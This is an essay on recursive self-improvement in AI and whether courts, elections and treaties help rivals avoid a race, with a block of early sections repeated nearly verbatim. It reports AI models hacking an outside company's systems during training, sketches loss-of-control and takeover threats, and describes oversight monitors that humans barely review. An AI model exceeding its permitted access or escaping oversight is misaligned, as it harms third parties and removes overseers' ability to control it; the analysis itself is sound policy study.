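# Political institutions and the risks of recursive self-improvement in AI

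## Recursive self-improvement and why institutions matter to it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round of research. No company or government is known to have achieved this, though several companies are trying. Whoever runs the process could gain a great deal of power, and rivals who fear falling behind have a reason to hurry. Whether they race or reach an agreement may depend on existing institutions, such as courts, elections and treaties, though researchers disagree about how much.

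### How the loop works

The most detailed public account is *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the San Francisco company that makes the Claude models. The account relies largely on the company's internal records.

Building a leading model takes engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computers and oversee training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea. AI was first used for the engineering. Around 2023, Anthropic's staff were pasting snippets of code from chatbots into their files. By 2025 they had coding agents, which edit whole files and run programs on their own, and agents now delegate hours of work to other agents. In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

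The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. That doesn't mean eight times as much research got done, and Anthropic itself thinks the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, applied standard economic assumptions to the figure and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

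The next step after writing code is running experiments toward a goal that a person has set. Anthropic tests every new Claude model by asking it to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible, while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved roughly a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These results depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't show how much faster real training has become.

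Choosing the experiments is harder, and there is less evidence that AI can do it. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best expected results. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

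In a second test, Anthropic measured judgement directly. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. These results suggest that Claude is useful for catching a researcher's mistakes but still some way from replacing a good researcher's judgement.

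Full recursive self-improvement would mean that an AI system could design and train its own successor without anyone setting the direction. Systems still lack what Anthropic calls "research taste", the ability to judge which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an idea. Anthropic argues that progress could compound even without it, since most advances come from trying things and fixing what breaks. It also concedes that speeding up one part of a process tends to move the delay somewhere else. For example, its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

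### From a loop to an explosion

A closed loop would bring about an intelligence explosion, meaning a very rapid rise in AI capability, only if each round of improvement sped up the next. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because although more capable systems find improvements faster, researchers use up the easy improvements first and the remaining ones take more work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a condition for when the first effect outweighs the second. It depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. Suppose efficiency rises by 1%, with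 no extra staff or chips. If the flow of new improvements then rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates by itself. If it rises by exactly 1%, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it rises by less, progress gradually fizzles out. They call the first case self-sustaining acceleration and reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stricter case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time.

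Sceptics doubt that the condition could hold for long. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), cites the philosopher David Thorstad for the point that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is a strong assumption. The historical record supports him, since steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI research also needs experiments, which need chips, and greater intelligence would not make it possible to manufacture chips overnight. Genewein and colleagues accept that growth in finite systems normally bends into an S-shaped curve. But they reply that nobody knows where the bend comes for AI research, which has only begun to automate, so growth could continue for a long way before it flattens.

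### The measurements in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale used, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI. The scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and none of the work measured reached AL5. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives the starting point as 1% in March.

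The jump is striking, but Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models to do the rating. "Leads" also still means working under a human supervisor. OpenAI made a comparable claim the same month in a post titled *Research acceleration*. It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people still set the priorities.

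Neither figure shows whether the company as a whole is moving faster. To find out, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's technical card for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it counts models not yet on sale. METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain it.

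METR attaches many caveats. The tasks are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. METR dismissed the informal Slack polls as very weak evidence. In those polls, staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster. Researchers told METR that they mostly use Claude as an assistant and that fully autonomous contributions remain a small part of the work.

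A doubled pace is still a different thing from a self-sustaining one, and Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of the distance between them. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

*return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms*

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, measuring capability on Epoch's index, which combines many tests into one score. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Staff reported a fourfold gain in output over roughly the same period. If they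 are right, each point made research about 9% more productive.

So the loop fell short of the threshold even with the fourfold figure, which is probably too high. I would not rely on the threshold's exact value, because it comes from a self-described back-of-the-envelope calculation with almost no direct evidence for the middle term.

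## Recursive self-improvement and why institutions matter to it

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the next round. No company or government has publicly claimed to have achieved this, though several companies are trying. Whoever runs the process could gain a great deal of power, and rivals who fear falling behind have a reason to hurry. Whether they race or reach an agreement may depend on existing institutions, such as courts, elections and treaties, though researchers disagree about how much these matter.

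### How the loop works

The most detailed public account is *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It draws largely on Anthropic's internal records.

Building a leading model takes engineering and research. Engineers write code, set up the computers and oversee training, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and pick the next idea. AI was first used for the engineering. Around 2023 Anthropic's staff were pasting short snippets of code from chatbots into their files. By 2025 they had coding agents, which edit whole files and run programs on their own, and agents now hand hours of work to other agents. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

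The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because coding is only part of the job and more code is not necessarily better code. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used standard economic assumptions to infer from this figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

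The next stage after writing code is running experiments toward a goal that a person has set. Anthropic gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved roughly a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview achieved roughly a 52-fold speed-up in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. These results depend heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so they don't show how much faster real training has become.

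Choosing the experiments is harder, and there is less evidence about it. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A weak supervisor alone performs worse than a strong model trained on correct answers, and the score was the share of that gap the agents could close. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, with computing that cost about $18,000. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

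Anthropic also tested judgement more directly, by taking 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showing its models the work up to that point and asking for the next step. Another Claude model, acting as judge, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments at which the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Claude therefore seems useful for catching a researcher's mistakes but still some way from replacing a good researcher's judgement.

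The loop would close when a system could design and train its own successor without people setting the direction. People still supply "research taste", which means knowing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to drop an idea. Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never acquires this taste, since most advances come from scaling something up and fixing what breaks. It also concedes that speeding up one part of a process tends to move the delay to another part. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at the company.

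### From a loop to an explosion

An intelligence explosion, meaning a very rapid rise in AI capability, requires each round of improvement to speed up the next, so a closed loop would not cause one by itself. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

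The weak point in Good's argument is the word "unquestionably". More capable systems find improvements faster, but researchers use up the easy improvements first, and the remaining ones take more work. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give a condition for when progress accelerates despite this. It depends on algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of capability. If a 1% rise in efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, with no extra staff or chips, the result is what they call self-sustaining acceleration. If the flow rises by exactly 1%, progress continues at a steady exponential rate, and if it rises by less, progress gradually fizzles out.

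Sceptics doubt that the condition could hold for long. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), cites the philosopher David Thorstad's point that sustained hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising, is a strong assumption. History supports the doubt, since steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. AI research also needs experiments, which require chips that better ideas alone do not supply. Genewein and colleagues accept that growth in finite systems typically follows an S-shaped curve, but add that nobody knows at what point growth will slow for AI research, which has only begun to be automated. AI could still improve a great deal before progress levels off.

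### The measurements in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its own AI research Claude performs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the scale, which comes from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the technology, and runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3 the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* instead gives the starting point as 1% in March. Anthropic found no area where Claude had reached AL5.

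The jump is striking, but Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records and used its own models for the rating. OpenAI, its main rival, made a comparable claim the same month in a post titled *Research acceleration*. It said that, by its own measurements, it had achieved an "automated research intern", a system that handles well-defined tasks lasting a few days while people still set the priorities.

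Neither claim shows whether a company as a whole is moving faster. To find out, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's technical card for its Haiku 5.5 model had given a figure of 1.7; METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR attributes around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI, with much uncertainty, and is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the speed-up.

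METR also warns that the tasks are easy to check, which may make the models look more capable than they are, and that growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. It gave very little weight to informal Slack polls in which staff guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Anthropic's researchers said that AI mostly assists them and that fully autonomous contributions do not yet drive the work, though METR saw signs that this could change soon.

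A doubled pace is still a different thing from a self-sustaining one, and Cunningham and colleagues have made a rough estimate of the distance between them. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

*return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms*

They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, measuring capability on an Epoch index that combines many tests into one score. The middle term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above the model that Anthropic released in February 2025. If a staff survey that reported a fourfold gain from using Claude is accurate, each of those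 points raised productivity by about 9%.

So the loop fell short even with the fourfold figure, which is very likely too high. The exact threshold deserves little weight, because the calculation is rough and there is almost no direct evidence for the middle term. The trend matters more, and Cunningham and colleagues think the return on each point has been rising. They do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

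### Why the loop is a problem for institutions

Recursive self-improvement is hard to govern because it is fast, it could give someone a decisive advantage, its accident risk falls on everyone, and its progress stays hidden inside laboratories.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask readers to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 squeezed into ten years. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks." The case for expecting such compression is mostly arithmetic. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about tenfold a year while the computing power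 available to run models grows about 2.5-fold, so the population of AI researchers could grow 25-fold a year, compared with less than 5% for human research effort.

That is an extrapolation from the trends of early 2025, and the sceptics' objections apply to it. But institutions could struggle with a much milder acceleration, because many of them run on fixed calendars. Anthropic writes that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates." Human attention is already scarce inside the company. Mint reports that one of Anthropic's monitoring systems flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for further automated review, and that people see about 50 of them.

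A fast loop could also produce a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. If two developers improve at the same steady exponential rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays constant. If the rate itself rises with capability, the ratio widens, and the follower cannot catch up by working equally hard. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could lead to large differences in power between firms or states. They also expect acceleration to come sooner in narrow, easily checked work such as software and mathematics than in most other fields, so a runaway lead there would not necessarily bring an equal lead in industry or war. A rival government may act before it knows whether the lead extends that far.

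The accident risk concerns alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend. Today's models rarely misbehave, but Anthropic warns that if models build their successors, the faults could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control. A developer who hurries gets much of the benefit, while the harm from losing control of a system would fall on people who never had a say. In a small early example of such misbehavior, OpenAI paused some training after it found that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company, as Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Developers mostly decide for themselves how much effort to put into preventing such failures. The Business Times reports that Anthropic used about 6% of the computing power for its AI research on safety work in a sample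 week in July, a count the company called conservative.

Outsiders can see little of this. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose statement appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), concedes that policy makers struggle to judge the rate of progress because most research happens within the leading laboratories. Even METR's review gave the public only part of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish argues that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He has a point, but the same details would also let outsiders check a developer's claims.

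The company's own account is not a good substitute. When METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic risk report from February, it found that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion and overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. OpenAI described recursive self-improvement in a December 2025 post as potentially dangerous if researchers do not share information about it, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

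Solving alignment would not solve the political problem. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against the common assumption that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, and they list other "grand challenges" that rapid progress would bring. One is human takeover, in which the people who control obedient superintelligent systems use them to rule everyone else. Others are new weapons of mass destruction, the lock-in of one group's values, the moral status of digital minds, claims to resources in space, and damage to a society's ability to reason about any of this. Aligned AI could help with some of these. But they think agreements to share power are feasible only if the parties make them before an intelligence explosion, since a party that has already won has less reason to sign.

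### The terms of the dispute and five views

In a race, rivals develop AI faster than each would choose to if the others slowed down too. Pacing means deliberately slowing or pausing development so that safety work and institutions can catch up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for pacing in an essay of 12 September 2026, while METR was still examining Anthropic's data. Power is concentrated when one person, company, state or body holds the most capable AI and no other can effectively check it.

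A government is accountable if courts, legislatures, a free press or voters can check, punish and remove the people who run it. It is stable if its rules and obligations outlast a change of leader. A durable one-party state may be stable without being accountable, while a democracy in which each new government drops its predecessor's commitments is accountable but not very stable. US officials now use "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, so the phrase in an American document does not necessarily refer to machines that surpass people.

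People hold five competing views on what recursive self-improvement implies for politics. Some expect stable, accountable governments to reach agreement more readily, because their promises outlast any one leader and their citizens can punish them for breaking those promises. Others blame the race itself, and think almost any government will take risks once it believes a rival is about to win. A third group wants democracies to get ahead first and then negotiate from strength. Supporters of a single controlling authority argue that the pressure to race will last as long as there are independent rivals. Their opponents want several holders of advanced AI, each able to restrain the others, because they think nobody could correct or remove a single authority if it went wrong.

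## The view that stable, accountable government makes cooperation likelier

An agreement to slow AI research faces a commitment problem because one side may later have both the power and the motive to break it. A developer that signs in good faith today may find next year that a few months of secret work would give it a decisive advantage. Its rivals can foresee this, so they may refuse to sign. Supporters of stable, accountable government think it makes such promises easier to believe. Most of their arguments come from research on war and public debt, and some fit AI much better than others.

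In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states can make commitments more credible by tying their own hands, as Reiter (2025) recounts in a study of American security commitments. Others have a reason to believe a promise if breaking it is impossible or would seriously harm the state that made it. Courts, voters and legislatures can impose such constraints even on an unwilling leader.

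### Promises between states

Voters can make a leader's commitments more credible through audience costs, the domestic political penalties for breaking a public promise. Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, modelled an international crisis as a contest of endurance in which each leader chooses at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Continued escalation is therefore evidence that the leader is willing to fight, because a bluffer would have done better to quit early. In the model, the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and publicly known differences in military strength have no direct effect once the crisis has begun. Fearon concluded that democracies should be able to signal their intentions more credibly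 than authoritarian states.

Fearon's argument is about leaders who make threats, whereas agreeing to pause AI research is a promise of restraint. The logic still applies if voters care whether their country keeps its word. Chiba and Johnson describe the argument that citizens who value their state's reputation are less likely to re-elect a leader who violates an international commitment. Political scientists disagree about how often voters behave this way. Audience costs could also hold a leader to the wrong promise. A president who has told voters that the country will win the AI race would lose support by agreeing to slow down.

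Secrecy greatly weakens audience costs, because voters cannot punish a breach they never hear about. Suppose breaking a promise would bring a leader a gain of 3, in arbitrary units, and exposure would bring a loss of 10. If exposure is 90% likely, the expected loss is 9 and the leader keeps the promise, but if it is 20% likely, the expected loss is only 2 and the leader breaks it. AI research may be closer to the second case, since a data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or testing ideas for the next model.

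*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), an analysis of a race to superintelligence, classes a public statement as a relatively weak commitment device because it does not change a state's payoffs enough to make cooperating the better choice whatever its rival does. According to the paper, no realistic commitment could do that if the state believed its survival was at stake.

A treaty is also safer from one leader's change of mind if a legislature, coalition partner or court can block withdrawal. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty but does not say who may end one, and George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote. Congress can close this gap by law. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of senators or an act of Congress. A similar law could protect an AI treaty from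 open withdrawal. It would do little to stop a government from staying in the treaty and secretly breaking it, because legislators would not vote on a secret training run.

*Why Democratic Bargains Are Reliable*, a chapter of Charles Lipson's book *Reliable Partners*, argues that open politics is a reason to trust democracies, along with constitutions and voters. Leaders debate policy in public, opposition parties look for their mistakes and journalists publish leaks. Foreign governments can therefore judge whether a democracy intends to comply with an agreement, and they may have warning if its intentions change. Lipson also considers leadership succession a structural advantage of democracies, because a change of leader is less likely to cast doubt on the state's obligations.

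Open politics reveals a country's intentions for AI research better than its progress. A rival could follow a debate in Congress about whether to extend a pause, but not the experiments inside private laboratories, as the redactions to METR's review of Anthropic suggest. The risk of a leak still discourages cheating, because a large secret project needs many skilled people and any of them might talk. Recursive self-improvement would weaken this deterrent, because fewer people would need to know about a project if AI systems did most of the research.

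The remaining argument concerns states that are already strong. Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* that the order the winners of major wars built depended on their ability to make commitments and restrain themselves. Weaker states fear that a strong one will dominate or abandon them, and Talbert's (2019) review of the book explains that binding institutions help allay both fears. The strong state accepts limits on its power, and in return the others accept its leadership. A country with a lead in AI could do something similar by admitting foreign inspectors or giving other states a vote on how it uses its most capable systems.

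Secrecy is less of a problem for Ikenberry's argument than for the other arguments about states, because the weaker parties would have their own people inside the institution. But a war's winner accepts limits after it has won, whereas the leader in recursive self-improvement could keep extending its advantage after signing, until the others could no longer enforce any of its commitments. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praised Ikenberry's book but was sceptical of binding institutions even in the cases the book covers, such as NATO and the World Trade Organization.

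Most of these arguments are strongest when both parties are democracies. Fearon suggested that clearer signals might ease the security dilemma "between democratic states". In this dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe. Lipson wrote about bargains among constitutional democracies. The AI rivalry that matters most is between the United States and China. These arguments would give China some reason to believe an American promise, but the United States would need other evidence, such as inspections, to believe a Chinese one.

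### Promises within a state

Foreign rivals are not the only people who may want to control a decisive technology. Parties and factions may fight over it too, unless they can lose power safely. Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, asks why anyone obeys the result of an election when they could rebel instead. He imagines a country that picks its government by tossing a coin. The winner takes the larger share of what there is to divide, and has to toss the coin again when its term is up. Nobody earns office by governing well, yet the peace may hold because the losers expect a turn later. They comply as long as:

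*loser's share now + expected value of later rounds > expected value of rebelling*

A hypothetical example shows how advanced AI could upset the balance. Suppose each term is worth 100, with 60 going to the winner and 40 to the loser, and both parties value each term at 80% of the one before. If every election is a fair coin toss, a party that has just lost can expect 40 now and 200 from later terms, or 240 in total. Suppose it would also have a 50% chance of winning a civil war, and the victor would take everything from then on. War is then worth 250 minus the losses from fighting, so the party accepts defeat if those losses would exceed 10. Now suppose the winner of this election will control AI that guarantees it every later election, and will keep 90 of the 100 in every term. The loser can expect only 50 from accepting defeat, so it does better by fighting unless the losses would exceed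 200.

The two sides could try to avoid this by signing a contract that gave each a permanent, fixed share. Przeworski thinks such a contract would fail under a dictator because it could not cover every situation in advance. A permanent ruler would decide whatever it left out, and could use that power to weaken the other side until the contract meant nothing. Democracies settle what they can in a constitution and leave the remaining decisions to whichever side holds office at the time. Advanced AI would raise many questions that no constitution anticipates, so the power to decide them would matter more than usual. A party that still expects its turn in office has less need to seize the technology or hurry its development before an election.

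Democracies are not always stable. Przeworski reported that presidential democracies had an expected life of 21 years, compared with 72 for parliamentary ones, and that democracies fell more often when one party held over two-thirds of the legislature. But he also reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1976. Good Authority's *Why do election losers accept their losses* describes his work as also a theory of democratic fragility, because democracy survives only if the losers keep complying. In the ECPS interview *Professor Przeworski*, he rejected the idea that democracy is in a worldwide crisis.

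Rulers can also make binding commitments to their own citizens. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, begin by asking what stops a king from keeping money he has borrowed. Concern for his reputation might, because he will want to borrow again. But a king whose throne is in danger cares little about future loans, and rulers have often defaulted under the strain of a major war. The English Crown under the Stuarts was an unreliable borrower even without that strain. In 1617 James I borrowed about £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but refused to return the principal, and the lenders were not repaid until 1628.

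Parliament removed James II in 1688 and changed the rules. The Crown now needed Parliament's consent to alter the terms of a loan. Parliament could audit how the government spent its funds, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. Parliament also agreed to raise enough tax to pay for the government, which took away the king's main motive for breaking his word. Lenders noticed the difference. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. Historians still dispute how much the settlement itself caused, a question that Gary Cox takes up in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*

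Audit is the part of the English arrangement most relevant to secret research. A legislature that funds a state AI project can ask where the money went, and large computing clusters are expensive enough to show up in a budget. The legislature would learn less about a private developer, and accounts alone would not reveal which experiments a cluster was running. The tax bargain is also relevant, because a pause would be easier to keep if it gave a government another way to protect itself in return for what it gave up.

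Private developers also have a commitment problem, which accountable government may help with. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that a company cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without outside enforcement, even if it wants to cooperate. If a court can punish any company that cheats, each can slow down with less fear that the others will cheat. The court has to be independent, or the government could excuse its favourite developer.

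All of this assumes that citizens could still remove a ruler who cheated. North and Weingast think the opposition to the Stuarts would probably have failed if the English Crown had had a standing army like the French or Spanish one. Przeworski argues that elections keep the peace partly because votes roughly show how many people would fight on each side. Once the ability to wage war becomes professional and technical, he writes, votes no longer measure it. A government whose soldiers and police were mostly AI systems would need the cooperation of even fewer people, so a promise to give up that power would have to take effect before the government gained it.

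### Stability and accountability apart

Accountability means that a person who breaks a promise suffers consequences, while stability determines how long the promise is likely to last. A government can have both properties, either one, or neither, and the arguments above lead to different predictions about these four cases.

| Government | Making a bargain | Keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable and accountable | Slow, because several bodies must consent, and leaders who expect to answer for a promise will promise less | Most reliable, provided that courts, voters or the press can discover a breach |
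| Stable and unaccountable | Quick once the leadership agrees, but rivals will want strong inspections | Reliable while the leadership benefits; little at home discourages a secret breach |
| Unstable and accountable | Possible, but rivals will discount anything due after the next election | Fairly reliable during the signer's term and doubtful after it |
| Unstable and unaccountable | One ruler's signature may be enough, though rivals will give little for it | Least reliable, because a ruler who fears being overthrown discounts the future heavily |

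Whether a stable but unaccountable government makes a better partner than an accountable but unstable one depends on the agreement. A limit on building new data centres would be hard to break unnoticed, and a durable one-party state might keep it for longer than a democracy that changes course every four years. A ban on certain kinds of research would be easier to break in secret, so a free press and independent courts would matter more.

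*Domestic Institutions and Credible Signals* measures a government's capacity to generate audience costs by the availability of alternative rulers and the difficulty of mobilizing against the incumbent. It finds that this capacity varies among autocracies, as well as between autocracies and democracies. A party committee that can replace its leader may hold him to a promise, while a personal dictator's colleagues may not dare to try. The committee's power reassures foreign governments only if they know about it.

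### Objections and replies

*The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that AI safety needs commitments lasting years or decades, but elections bring in new leaders who put competitiveness first. An elected leader may also give little weight to harm that would come after the next election. Supporters can answer that unelected rulers also have short horizons, particularly when they fear a coup or a war, and that a party usually expects to outlast its leader. Przeworski found that democracies were most likely to last when the head of government changed more often than once every five years but less often than once every two. If recursive self-improvement were fast enough, a reckless decision might also cause damage before the next election.

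Voters may want their country to win the AI race. An accountable government would then have good reason to race, and its rivals would learn this from its open politics. Supporters of the view have no complete answer to this objection. Audience costs and legislative vetoes help preserve a promise after a government has made it, but they do not make the government want to promise anything. Before signing an agreement, leaders would have to persuade the public that the race itself is dangerous.

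The comparison with seventeenth-century England is weaker where lobbying is concerned. Parliament represented the wealthy people who lent the Crown money, so the people who could veto a default were those it would hurt. By contrast, the companies that would profit from ending an AI pause are rich and well organised, while the people the pause protects are scattered, and many are foreigners with no vote. North and Weingast's account partly answers this objection. After 1688, anyone seeking a private favour from the state had to win over both Crown and Parliament, and the courts were an obstacle to many such favours, so capturing one institution was not enough. The same arrangement would help protect an agreement already in force, but it would also make a new one easier to block, because a lobby would have to win over only one of the bodies whose consent was required.

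A new government may also back out of its predecessor's deal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives the example of a 2023 US presidential order that required companies building powerful models to share safety details with the government. This oversight ended when the presidency changed hands. The example is weaker evidence against the view than it seems, because one president had issued the order alone and the next could cancel it alone. A statute would have been harder to undo but also harder to pass, especially in a divided country. Myrick (2025), in *Polarization and International Politics*, argues that extreme polarization undermines the advantages democracies have in foreign policy.

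Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, doubt that shared values explain why allies keep their word. They attribute NATO's reliability to geopolitical circumstances and to how much opportunity its members have to break their promises. If they are right, a rival deciding whether to trust an American pause would learn less from the United States being a democracy than from the ways the agreement allowed a later president to withdraw.

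## The view that the race itself matters more than the type of government

People who blame the race itself think two states might race to develop AI even if both had honest courts, a free press and leaders who meant what they promised. No world government exists to punish a state that breaks an agreement not to race, and the state that breaks it could gain power over everyone else. If this view is right, democracies and dictatorships that face the same rewards and dangers will tend to make the same choice.

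### Why promises fail when power is about to shift

The main theory behind this view comes from James Fearon, the political scientist who also modelled audience costs. War is destructive, so two rational states should both prefer a settlement that reflects their relative strength. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that they sometimes fail to reach one partly because each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. The other reason is the commitment problem, which can lead to war even between states that understand each other's strength and motives perfectly.

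Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both would rather live in peace than fight a duel. An effective sheriff could keep the peace, but without one, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often enforce a bargain by refusing to cooperate with anyone who has cheated them, but here the victim may not survive to retaliate.

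The same problem arises when one side's power is about to grow. For example, an older power and a rising rival might share 100 units a year for two years. The older power would win a war today with 70% probability, each side loses 10 by fighting, and the winner keeps everything for both years. Fighting now is therefore worth 130 to the older power (70% of 200, minus 10). By next year it would have only a 10% chance of winning, so a war then would be worth nothing to it (10% of 100, minus 10), and the rival could safely take the whole 100. The most the rival can offer now is this year's 100, which is less than 130, so the older power attacks. Both would do better if the rival gave it 60 this year and 75 next year, but nothing would force the rival to hand over the 75 once next year came.

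The speed of the shift strongly affects whether payments can keep the peace. If the older power's chance of winning fell only to 60%, a war next year would still be worth 50 to it, so the rival would have to keep paying at least that much. Payments of 85 this year and 50 next year would then prevent war. Recursive self-improvement could produce a faster shift, and rivals might not see it coming.

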